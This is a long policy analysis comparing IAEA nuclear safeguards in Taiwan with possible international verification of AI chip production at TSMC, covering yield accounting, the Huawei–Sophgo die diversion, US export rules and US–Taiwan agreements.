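Counting fuel can't reveal a laboratory that has never held any. To find one, the agency depends on the Additional Protocol's measures, which Taiwan accepted by letter in 1998. Inspectors used the protocol's wider access three times in the year, twice at NARI and once at Tsing Hua. They also took environmental samples at Tsing Hua on 18 March 2025. Inspectors typically take these samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Samples of this kind raised questions in 2004 about old plutonium experiments.

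These measures would have helped inspectors find the hot cells that INER was hiding in 1987, because the protocol requires a government to describe every building on a nuclear site. The computer simulations and explosive tests would have been much harder to find, because they could take place away from nuclear sites. Every visit in the log was to one of the five known nuclear sites, and none was to the military's Chungshan institute. This doesn't suggest there was anything to find at Chungshan, but it means that the agency's confidence about the rest of the island comes from sources other than visits, such as Taiwan's declarations, trade records and satellite images.

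### How the IAEA words its conclusion

Each year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement covering the previous year. The finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" is known as the "broader conclusion", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency draws this conclusion only after it has finished looking for both missing material and undeclared nuclear activities.

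The statement for 2025 came out in June 2026. Japan's regulator summarised it in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026):

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scope with Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75, with a note adding Taiwan | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full-scope with Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
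| Item-specific | 3 | Safeguarded material, facilities and other items remained in peaceful activities |

The IAEA reaches the same conclusion for Taiwan, which it calls "Taiwan, China" in its notes, as for the 75 states, but it does not count Taiwan as one of them.

Taiwan's two agreements are both item-specific, so strictly it belongs in the bottom row. The agency presumably puts it in the top row because of what it can inspect there. Taiwan treats all its nuclear material as American-supplied, which puts everything it declares under safeguards, and the 1998 letters provide the rest of the agency's access. The letters are essential. In June 2026, Japan told the Board that without an Additional Protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material in a state as a whole (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*).

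Japan first received the broader conclusion for 2003, and Taiwan probably first received it for 2006. A much earlier year is unlikely, because diplomats were still discussing the plutonium samples in late 2004 and the agency would have wanted an explanation first.

The conclusion also affects how the agency inspects. Once it is satisfied that a country has no undeclared programme, it can make fewer routine visits and rely more on surprise ones, an approach called integrated safeguards. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, reports that 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024 were inspected this way. Taiwan's mix of inventory checks and occasional unannounced inspections looks much the same.

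The public statement doesn't explain how the agency reached its view of any one country. But the broader conclusion is much harder to establish than the finding inspectors could have offered in 1987, that no fuel was missing from the TRR.

### After the last reactor closed

Taiwan Power took its last reactor, Maanshan Unit 2, offline at 10 p.m. on 17 May 2025, according to Chao, Wei and Yang in *Taiwan’s Nuclear Phase-out*. An IAEA inspector visited the next day to prepare for an inventory check, which took place on 25 May. Inspectors checked both Maanshan units on 5 June, and the agency spent another ten person-days there on technical work later that month.

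The closure explains only part of the rise in the total from 40 person-days in the second half of 2024 to 68 in the first half of 2025. Equipment, technical service and the site survey account for 27 of the 28 extra days, and nearly half of those 27 were spent at Chinshan and Kuosheng before the closure.

The closure of Maanshan changed the kind of diversion that inspectors have to worry about. While a reactor is in service, its operator has to open it regularly to replace fuel. Inspectors visited Unit 2 four times between 21 October and 30 November 2024, apparently to follow one such refuelling. Now that every reactor is closed, the amount of plutonium no longer grows, and the main opportunity to divert any comes when fuel moves from a reactor or pool into a cask.

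The closure also weakened one source of American influence, the threat to withhold reactor fuel. That threat matters little while Taiwan has no reactor running, but it would matter again if one restarted.

Maanshan is the plant being considered for restart. In December 2025, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin would not guarantee a restart by 2028 and said the safety inspections could take from 18 months to six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mothballed Taiwan nuclear power plant's safety check could take years* (2025). The regulator had begun its substantive review by May 2026, when it took outside experts to see the used-fuel pool and the containment building (Washinmura, *Nuclear Safety Commission Conducts Two-Day Inspection for Maanshan Plant Restart*, 2026). If the 18 months to six years are counted from that month, the inspections would end between late 2027 and the spring of 2032.

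A restart also has to meet three conditions: safety, a solution for nuclear waste, and public consensus. The Taiwan Climate Action Network, to which Chao and his co-authors belong, points out that people disagree about what these conditions mean. Taiwan has no permanent disposal site for nuclear waste, and no law for choosing one for its most radioactive waste. Opponents can therefore say that the waste condition is unmet, while others suggest that finishing the dry stores would be enough.

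### What Taiwan lacks as a non-member

Taiwan cannot vote at the General Conference or speak at Board meetings. When the Board discussed the 2025 safeguards results in June 2026, Japan and the European Union commented on them. Taiwan, which the agency had inspected, had no delegation there to question a finding or ask for more resources.

Taiwan also can't formally join multilateral nuclear treaties, as the White House noted in 2014, so it arranges substitutes. It writes a national report on used fuel and radioactive waste, and the Nuclear Safety Commission had foreign experts review an earlier edition. In 2024 the regulator met separately with its Japanese and American counterparts and took part in an emergency exercise organised by the OECD's nuclear agency. In September 2025 its staff planned to attend an OECD working group on reactor oversight, where the IAEA is an observer.

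American help is especially important. Under the 2013 AIT–TECRO agreement, the two sides will promote "participation in international conferences" on safeguards, among other things. In September 2025 the US Department of Energy and three American laboratories held a three-day meeting in Taipei about IAEA guidance on radioactive materials, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Technical Exchange Meeting on Radiological Safety and Security, 2025* (2025). Taiwan could read the guidance itself, but used the meeting to go through it with the Americans. A year later the Nuclear Safety Commission signed a cooperation memorandum with the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a professional body outside the IAEA.

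These substitutes take effort and depend on others being willing to provide them. Beijing has been working harder to keep Taiwan out of international organisations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan* (2026). Nuclear safety has sometimes been an exception. In 2014 the White House reported that Taiwan had working relationships with civilian authorities on the mainland.

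No public evidence shows that Taiwan's lack of IAEA membership weakens inspections there. Inspectors visit without notice, enter research buildings, take samples and install equipment, and no hidden nuclear work from after 1988 has come to light. Membership doesn't guarantee access either. Iran and Ukraine are both members, but the European Union told the Board that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities, or the broader conclusion for Ukraine. Iran had suspended cooperation, and Ukraine was at war.

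Not being an IAEA member so far seems to have made it harder for Taiwan's regulator to keep up with other countries' practice. It could also affect inspections if a dispute arose. Suppose a sample from NARI contained plutonium particles, which Taiwan attributed to experiments in the 1970s but the IAEA suspected were recent. A member could argue its case to the Board and look for allies before any vote, but Taiwan would have to persuade the IAEA's staff before the matter reached the Board, or rely on the United States to argue for it.

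## What would inspectors have to count at a Taiwanese chip fab?

Inspectors would have to count silicon wafers, the dies on them (the rectangles of circuitry that do the computing) and the finished chips that leave the packaging plant. The hardest figure to check would be the yield, the share of dies that work, because a company that understated it could keep the surplus. Even an accurate count would not show who ends up with the dies. In a case that came to light in 2024, dies that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had made for another Chinese customer were used in Huawei's AI processors, although American sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC.

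### From wafer to finished chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are silicon discs about 30 cm across. The industry calls this front-end work. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a law firm's guide to an American export rule, lists the main operations as photolithography, etching and deposition. The fab projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, etches material away along the pattern and deposits new material on top. It repeats these steps for each layer of the circuit, which usually takes months in all. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies.

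Some of the dies have defects, so the fab or a contractor tests each one with electrical probes, records which ones work and saws the wafer apart. For an AI chip, a packaging plant then mounts one or more working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data at the rate the dies need. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. After a final test, the chips go to companies that build them into servers.

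TSMC does the two steps that are hardest to move elsewhere, making the logic dies and packaging the chips. It makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic dies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. In late 2025 most AI chips used versions of TSMC's "five-nanometer" process, which probably only two or three plants could run. TSMC also dominates the packaging, and no other company offers it at comparable scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

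The 90 per cent figure is TSMC's share, and Taiwan's is somewhat smaller. TSMC also has an advanced fab in Arizona, so inspectors who visited only Taiwan would miss part of the company's output.

### How many, of what kind, and for whom

An agreement could cap the number of AI chips, forbid certain designs or forbid sales to certain buyers, and each rule needs a different check. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes all three rules. Its inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and they would monitor memory plants and packaging as well as fabs. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

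Inspectors would have to count chips by type, because fabs use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone processors. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart for now, since AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the memory is added only at the packaging plant. To identify the chips on a wafer at the fab, an inspector would have to see the design or put a die under a microscope.

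The company already has that information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries, the fabs that manufacture other companies' designs, can see much of each design. An independent laboratory could take finished chips apart to check. The paper also suggests enlisting the companies that sell chip-design software, such as Synopsys and Cadence.

Inspectors can't tell from a die who will end up using it, so the third rule depends on records. Under the MIRI draft, governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Governments would also keep a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days.

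### What researchers have proposed

The idea of tracking chips from the factory predates the draft treaty. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Chips would save occasional snapshots of their work, and developers would keep records that explained the snapshots. These measures wouldn't help much if somebody could secretly amass untracked chips, so the third part of the system was to monitor the supply chain.

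Later researchers have paid more attention to what chips do than to how many there are. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, mostly for use in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and counted the measures in each:

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
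| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chips through production | 6 |
| Inspection of fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on fab equipment | 2 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |

The three proposals that would send inspectors into fabs are *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The table slightly understates the interest in fabs because it leaves the MIRI draft out of this group, although the draft provides for monitoring at the plants.

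In the system Scher and Thiergart describe, the main companies in the supply chain would register their plants with a central verifier and document each transfer of components. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit the stock to look for unauthorised production and check each plant's capacity against what the company claimed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year, given enough political will.

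They are less sure about tracking raw materials and machine parts, which they think would take one to three years to set up. One problem is that few materials are specific to AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the things governments could control, but a blank wafer can just as easily become phone chips.

Counting the machines is more promising. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine can expose only so many wafers a day, so an inspector who knows how many machines a fab has can calculate an upper limit on its output. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should let such equipment spread only to places likely to accept verification, which would also limit the number of plants to monitor.

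Each chip needs an identifier that inspectors can still rely on after it leaves the fab. Scher and Thiergart say ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined government, because someone could copy them. They prefer to give each chip a secret digital key or to identify it by tiny physical variations that no manufacturer can reproduce, and they expect a secure version to take one to three years.

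In the meantime, human inspectors can count chips, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they could start in data centres almost immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they compare serial numbers with the owner's inventory and with the numbers reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It warns that this works only if the inspectors already have a record of which chips should be there. The packaging plant is the natural place to start that record, because a chip's identity is not final until it is packaged.

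It also cites a 2026 case in which American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, accusing them of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors may therefore need to check the identities of the people who show them round as carefully as they check the chips.

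### A worked count

Suppose a company makes 100,000 AI chips with two dies each, so it needs 200,000 working dies. Suppose also that a wafer has room for 60 dies and that 70 per cent of them work. These round numbers are illustrative, as companies rarely publish the real ones.

60 × 0.70 = 42 working dies per wafer

200,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 4,760 wafers

Now suppose that the company declares the right number of wafers but says that only 65 per cent of the dies worked:

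| | What happened (70%) | What the company declares (65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 4,760 | 4,760 |
| Places for dies | 285,700 | 285,700 |
| Working dies | 200,000 | 185,700 |
| Failed dies | 85,700 | 100,000 |
| Two-die chips | 100,000 | 92,900 |

The false declaration hides about 14,300 dies, enough for about 7,100 chips, even though every wafer in the fab's records is accounted for. Each percentage point by which the fab understates its yield hides about 1,430 chips.

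Hiding 7,100 chips would seriously breach an agreement like MIRI's. Even if each chip were only as powerful as one H100, together they would be almost 450 times the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the size of training run they want to prohibit. At the same efficiency, the hidden chips would need less than two days. They might also be hard to find, because satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

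Inspectors could detect the false declaration by counting the scrap, because the company has declared 100,000 failed dies but has only 85,700. The MIRI draft treats defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it forbids unauthorised salvage. It leaves the precise definitions to an annex, so it is unclear whether this rule would cover a die that fails at the fab. If it did, the company could not produce the other 14,300 failed dies unless it passed off dies from another batch.

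Inspectors could also pick wafers and test the dies themselves. Suppose the declared yield implies an average of 39 working dies per wafer, but the true average is 42. If each die works or fails independently, the number varies from wafer to wafer by about 3.5, so testing one wafer couldn't reliably reveal the difference. The average of 25 wafers varies by only about 0.7, so a gap of three would be clear. Inspectors would need more wafers than this because real defects tend to cluster, and they would have to keep going back because yields usually improve as engineers get used to a new product.

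Deciding what counts as a working die also takes some judgement. A manufacturer can switch off the faulty part of a large die and sell the rest as a slower product. A company could therefore claim that dies had failed when it had only downgraded them, so inspectors would need to agree with the company beforehand on what a failed die is.

Counting memory stacks gives inspectors a separate check. If each chip carries eight stacks, the 7,100 hidden chips need about 57,000 stacks beyond those used in the declared chips. Other companies make the memory, so the cheater would need a supplier's help or a plausible account of where the stacks went. The 1971 nuclear agreement uses the same kind of cross-check by having both the United States and Taiwan notify the IAEA of a shipment.

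A company could instead hide whole wafers. The same 7,100 chips would take 340 extra wafers, which would fit in 14 of the 25-wafer boxes that fabs use. Cameras could record the boxes but not what was on the wafers, and a large fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month. Inspecting the masks, the plates that carry the patterns, would help. Each design needs its own set of masks, and lithography machines log their exposures, so inspectors could use the log for one set to estimate how many wafers carried that design. But the company keeps the log, so inspectors would need a way to check that nobody had edited it.

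Nobody seems to have tested any of this against people seriously trying to cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommended such exercises in 2024, and a good first one would test whether inspectors can detect an understated yield.

### How does this compare with counting plutonium?

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium is to measure. At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error alone can hide a significant quantity of plutonium. Dies are solid, separate objects, so two people who honestly count the same tray should get the same number. Uncertainty about yield comes mostly from having to trust the company's tests, which inspectors can repeat.

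Inspectors would also have far fewer places to visit than the 1,300 or more that the IAEA covers. Koopmanschap and Barten count only a handful of relevant fabs, packaging plants and memory producers in the world. They also think that a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex to hide. INER, by contrast, was able to hide its hot cells among ordinary laboratories.

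Many of the tools already exist. Scher and colleagues quote a count of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals in use by the IAEA. They also cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for thirteen years and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would be harder for chips, because a finished AI chip fits in a coat pocket and inspectors at a packaging plant would have to search people as well as vehicles.

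Trade secrets would cause more trouble at a fab than at most nuclear sites. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and some inspectors might come from countries with their own chip industries. Even yield is secret, because a customer could use it to bargain over price and a rival could use it to judge how far behind TSMC it was. Harack's team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that a verification scheme might be reasonable for road-traffic patterns but impractical for the formula for Coca-Cola. A fab's process recipes are much closer in sensitivity to the Coca-Cola formula.

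In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing such secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach for chip designs, in which a small group of experts from each country works under strict information security. The IAEA already has a similar rule in Taiwan, where it may tell the United States what inspectors learn only in limited circumstances. But the IAEA was protecting information about a few reactors, and a leak from TSMC could be worth far more to whoever received it.

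Lawful military use makes the rule harder to write. Taiwan promised in 1971 not to use listed nuclear items for any military purpose, so listed plutonium in a weapons laboratory would have been a violation. Armies can use AI chips for many things that no proposed agreement would forbid. The MIRI draft restricts large training runs no matter who does them, so delivering chips to a defence ministry would not by itself be a breach. The draft also allows gentler checks at sensitive military sites, which Scher and colleagues admit might look unfair to everyone else.

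Chips also change quickly. Plutonium's properties have not changed since Taiwan signed the agreement, so the IAEA can keep using a planning figure of 8 kg for decades. A limit on the number of chips would be out of date within a few years, as chips become more powerful and developers learn to do more with less computing. To help keep its limits current, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change some thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

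Finally, inspectors at a fab cannot count the chips that have already left. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. China held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to unidentified owners. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips therefore have no known owner, far more than the 7,100 hidden at the fab. An agreement that began with the fabs would have to wait years for old chips to wear out before the fab count became a useful guide to how many chips exist.

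### The dies that reached Huawei

Sanctions had stopped Huawei from ordering chips from TSMC. TechSpot, citing unnamed sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, another Chinese company, which gave them to TSMC to manufacture. The Japan Times (2025), drawing on the same Reuters investigation, reported that the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched one in the Ascend 910B, Huawei's high-end AI processor. TSMC seems not to have known that the designs were Huawei's.

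Analysts put the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025). That is about 210 times the number hidden by the false yield in the worked count. The comparison is rough because the dies differ in size and power, but it suggests that far more chips could escape an agreement through a false customer than through false accounts.

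Even a perfect count at the fab might have missed all of these dies. TSMC could have correctly reported every wafer and every failed die, then shipped the rest to Sophgo, which had ordered them. The match was discovered from Huawei's finished processor, after the dies had left TSMC. Someone who asked what kind of die it was might have done better. Sophgo was an ally of Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. A large order for AI dies from such a company was a reason to ask who would use them.

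The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict noted. In April, Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply that the dies had sold for at least $500 million. BIS normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond, but it had taken no official action against TSMC by then.

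BIS had evidently not collected $1 billion by February 2026 either. That month it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million, which Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) describes as the second-highest penalty BIS had imposed in a case of its own. The highest was presumably still the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard disks to Huawei. No charge against or settlement with TSMC appears to have become public since.

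The US government changed its rules much faster than it punished anyone. On 16 January 2025, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires fabs to presume that an advanced logic chip needs an export licence. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome this presumption. An approved designer can attest that the chip is below the performance limit, the fab can package the chip itself outside restricted countries and verify its transistor count, or an approved packaging company can do so. The last two do not rely on the customer's word, and they put the check at the packaging stage, where treaty inspectors would probably want it too.

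A transistor count still does not identify the customer. A further American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Designers based in China and certain other countries, or with a parent company there, now need American approval to overcome the presumption. TSMC has reportedly held back shipments to both Chinese and other designers while it checks them, though it has not confirmed this. One source complained that the rule also covers processors for phones and cars, which shows that a check on AI chips can delay ordinary business too.

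TSMC has also widened its checks on customers, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported, citing Reuters. It now looks at their owners and main shareholders, the companies that will package their chips and the shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries outside China. Treaty inspectors would want most of the same information, and they could get it more easily by auditing TSMC's files than by investigating every customer themselves. It is unclear, though, whether anyone could give them the authority to audit those files.

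Checks of this kind might well have caught Sophgo, but they can't catch a buyer who passes them and later sends the chips elsewhere. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating suspected diversion by Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. It asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and checked on site the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If chip owners had been required to update a register every 90 days, inspectors would have had a list to check against much sooner.

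## Could the trilateral arrangement be copied for chip production?

Parts of the trilateral arrangement could be copied for chip production. The United States and Taiwan still make agreements through AIT and TECRO, and American export rules follow AI chips from one owner to the next, much as the 1971 inventory followed plutonium. But Taiwan would have to consent again, no inspectorate for chips exists, and the United States, which would back Taiwan's promises, is home to the main buyers of the chips. No government appears to have proposed such an arrangement, so how it would work has to be inferred from the nuclear case and from current trade and export policy.

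### A new agreement between AIT and TECRO

The legal form is the easiest part to copy. AIT and TECRO were the parties to a trade agreement in February 2026, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* names one government office on each side to carry it out and lets those offices rely on other authorities with the relevant powers. A chip agreement written this way could bring in BIS and Taiwan's economics ministry without listing every agency.

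The trade agreement defines Taiwan's territory as "the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization under that name, and China is also a member. A new chip body could in principle admit customs territories as well as states, so Taiwan would not need a sponsor. Beijing accepted the formula for trade, but it would probably resist its use for a limit on AI chips, which would be closer to arms control.

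Consent would be harder to obtain for a chip agreement. The parties signed the trilateral agreement three days before the IAEA's Board removed Taipei's representatives, so the agency's lawyers only had to argue that an existing agreement remained in force. A chip agreement would have no such precursor to rely on. Beijing was also absent from the IAEA until 1984, but it would presumably take part in chip negotiations from the start, because Washington would have little interest in a limit on AI chips that left out China.

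Taipei could not accept chip inspections as quickly as it accepted American nuclear demands in 1977, when an authoritarian government agreed within weeks. Because TSMC has private shareholders, Taiwan would need a law to let foreigners inspect it. The nuclear promises were simpler to carry out, since the government ran INER and owned Taiwan Power. An inspection law would probably be more contentious than the planned tariff changes for American-made cars, which were still stuck in Taiwan's legislature about five months after the trade agreement (Shu 2026, *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*).

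In 1998, Taiwan's regulator accepted the Additional Protocol's measures by letter, which suggests that a non-member can take on new duties without signing a treaty. During the talks on the 2013 nuclear agreement, according to the White House, TECRO also gave AIT a side letter stating that Taiwan intended to follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that it cannot join. In a chip agreement, letters could add new types of chip or change a performance limit. The 1998 letters are weaker evidence that Taiwan could start an inspection system by letter, because inspectors were already working there under binding agreements.

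### A list that grows

The 1971 inventory extended from American supplies to whatever Taiwan made with them. The foreign direct product rule in American export law is similar. A chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the fab used American technology, software or equipment to make it. The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 keeps this control in force for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

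The November rule also covers how people use the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. A covered American chip remains subject to the rule even inside a foreign-made server. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner needs permission even for chips it has already installed, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

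| | The 1971 inventory | American chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the coverage | Equipment, facilities or material from the United States | American chips, or chips made abroad with American technology or tools |
| What it extends to | Plutonium made with them, and other nuclear material used in them | Servers containing the chips, and the use of a data centre's computing power |
| Who keeps the records | The IAEA, which sends copies to both governments | Exporters and data centres |
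| Who agreed to it | Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA | The United States alone |

The spreading list carries over to chip production without the consent behind it. Under its export rules, the United States can refuse a licence or fine a company, but the rules do not require Taiwan to declare what its fabs make, and they do not give international inspectors access to the fabs.

Their legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also pressed Congress for a new law, apparently because it thought it needed one. If Taiwan agreed to coverage, that coverage would not depend on how broadly American courts interpret BIS's powers.

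Copying the 1971 wording literally would make the list far too long. Under that wording, any nuclear material used in a listed reactor also went on the list. If an American deposition machine were listed in the same way, every wafer that passed through it would go on the list, including wafers for phones and cars. Negotiators would have to define the list by product instead, perhaps as dies above a performance limit, high-bandwidth memory and finished AI chips.

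Temporary listing, which the 1971 agreement used for places such as warehouses, would also work badly. If a fab were listed only while it made AI dies, inspectors would be absent between production runs and might not know when the next one began. Listing every fab that can make AI dies would close this gap, but inspectors would then see a lot of production unrelated to AI.

The 2013 agreement offers better models. It treats every nuclear item in Taiwan as American-supplied, whoever sold it. For chips, this would be closer to the truth, because advanced fabs use American tools. The agreement also keeps an item under control until both sides agree it can no longer be used for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. A similar clause could remove old AI chips from the list once they are too weak to matter.

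### Who would inspect?

The 1971 negotiators could rely on the IAEA's existing inspectors, procedures and rules for visits. Taiwan also agreed to give the inspectors the legal immunities that the agency had already worked out with its members. No inspectorate for chips exists, so negotiators of a chip agreement would have to write equivalent rules and hire people who could apply them.

They would also have to decide who pays. According to the text the IAEA published, each party covered its own costs, and the agency repaid special expenses it had requested in writing. Inspection could cost a fab much more than it cost a research reactor. In the worked count of a fab's output, a wafer held 42 working dies. If inspectors held back 25 wafers for testing, they would delay 1,050 dies, enough for 525 two-die chips, and TSMC or its customer would want compensation.

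A clause in the 1971 agreement would help a new inspectorate get started. When the two governments reported an item, the IAEA could reply that it was not yet able to apply safeguards to it, and say when or on what conditions it could. With a similar clause, a chip inspectorate could begin with finished chips, which are easy to count, and add dies once it had a tested way to check yields.

### If the inspectors had to leave

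Fallback safeguards were easy to include in the trilateral agreement because the United States already had inspection rights in Taiwan and only suspended them. It has no comparable right to inspect TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so a chip agreement would have to create one.

A fallback that let American inspectors work alone if the international body failed could make the agreement less stable. That prospect would give Beijing a reason to tolerate the international body, as it did in the nuclear case. But Washington would have more to gain from the body's failure than it did in the nuclear case, when sole access to Taiwan's reactors was of little use to it. Sole access to TSMC's order books would show the United States what every Chinese customer was buying.

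A neutral fallback might work better. Inspectors from the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could take over, although all three have chip industries of their own. Alternatively, a plant that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips, as in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That would give Washington a strong reason to keep the inspectors in place, because American companies would otherwise lose their supply. But most of the harm would fall on Taiwan, which might have to halt its most important production because of a dispute between other governments.

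### Who depends on whom?

In the 1970s the United States could threaten to withhold reactor fuel, and most of the harm would have fallen on Taiwan. The nearest equivalent now is the American machinery, spare parts and design software that TSMC needs. Withholding those would quickly hurt American companies too, which depend on TSMC's chips. Taiwan still depends on the United States for arms and for whatever protection it can expect against China.

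The United States can use tariffs more freely, though they affect chips less than other goods. In late November 2026 the US Trade Representative's office proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, with maximum rates of 20 to 40 per cent. It said it intended to apply lower caps to those with trade deals, and Taiwan expected to keep its 15 per cent rate, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. The final rate will not be known until early 2027. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun explained in ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026) that these tariffs mainly affect farm and industrial goods, which make up a little over 20 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

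Chips and other technology products make up more than 70 per cent. Washington has yet to announce a separate tariff on chips. Cheng says an investment memorandum signed in January already secures Taiwan a rate of zero within a quota and at most 15 per cent above it (聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*). Washington could go back on those terms, but a heavy tariff would make American data centres more expensive to build.

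Taiwan secured its terms partly through investment. In July 2026, TSMC increased its planned US investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the increase. As those plants open, the United States will depend less on fabs in Taiwan, so Taipei might get better terms for a chip agreement now than in ten years.

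American pressure already works on narrower questions. Taiwan does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. In October 2026 its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said it would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make sending restricted hardware to China a criminal offence. He attributed some of these controls to commitments in the trade agreement but would not say when they would start, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

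A limit on production would be much harder to obtain than controls on smuggling, which cost TSMC little and serve American policy. TSMC could lose orders from its largest customers under a limit, and Washington would press Taiwan to accept one only if it wanted American companies to have fewer chips. American leverage ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons work because Washington wanted that result more than anything it would lose by insisting. Nothing in its current chip policy suggests that it wants to limit AI chips as much.

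If it ever did, it could offer rewards as well as threats. In the 2013 agreement, AIT committed to trying to ensure a "reliable and timely supply of nuclear fuel" for Taiwan. A chip agreement could similarly promise machines, parts and low tariffs as long as Taiwan complied.

### A proxy with a stake in the outcome

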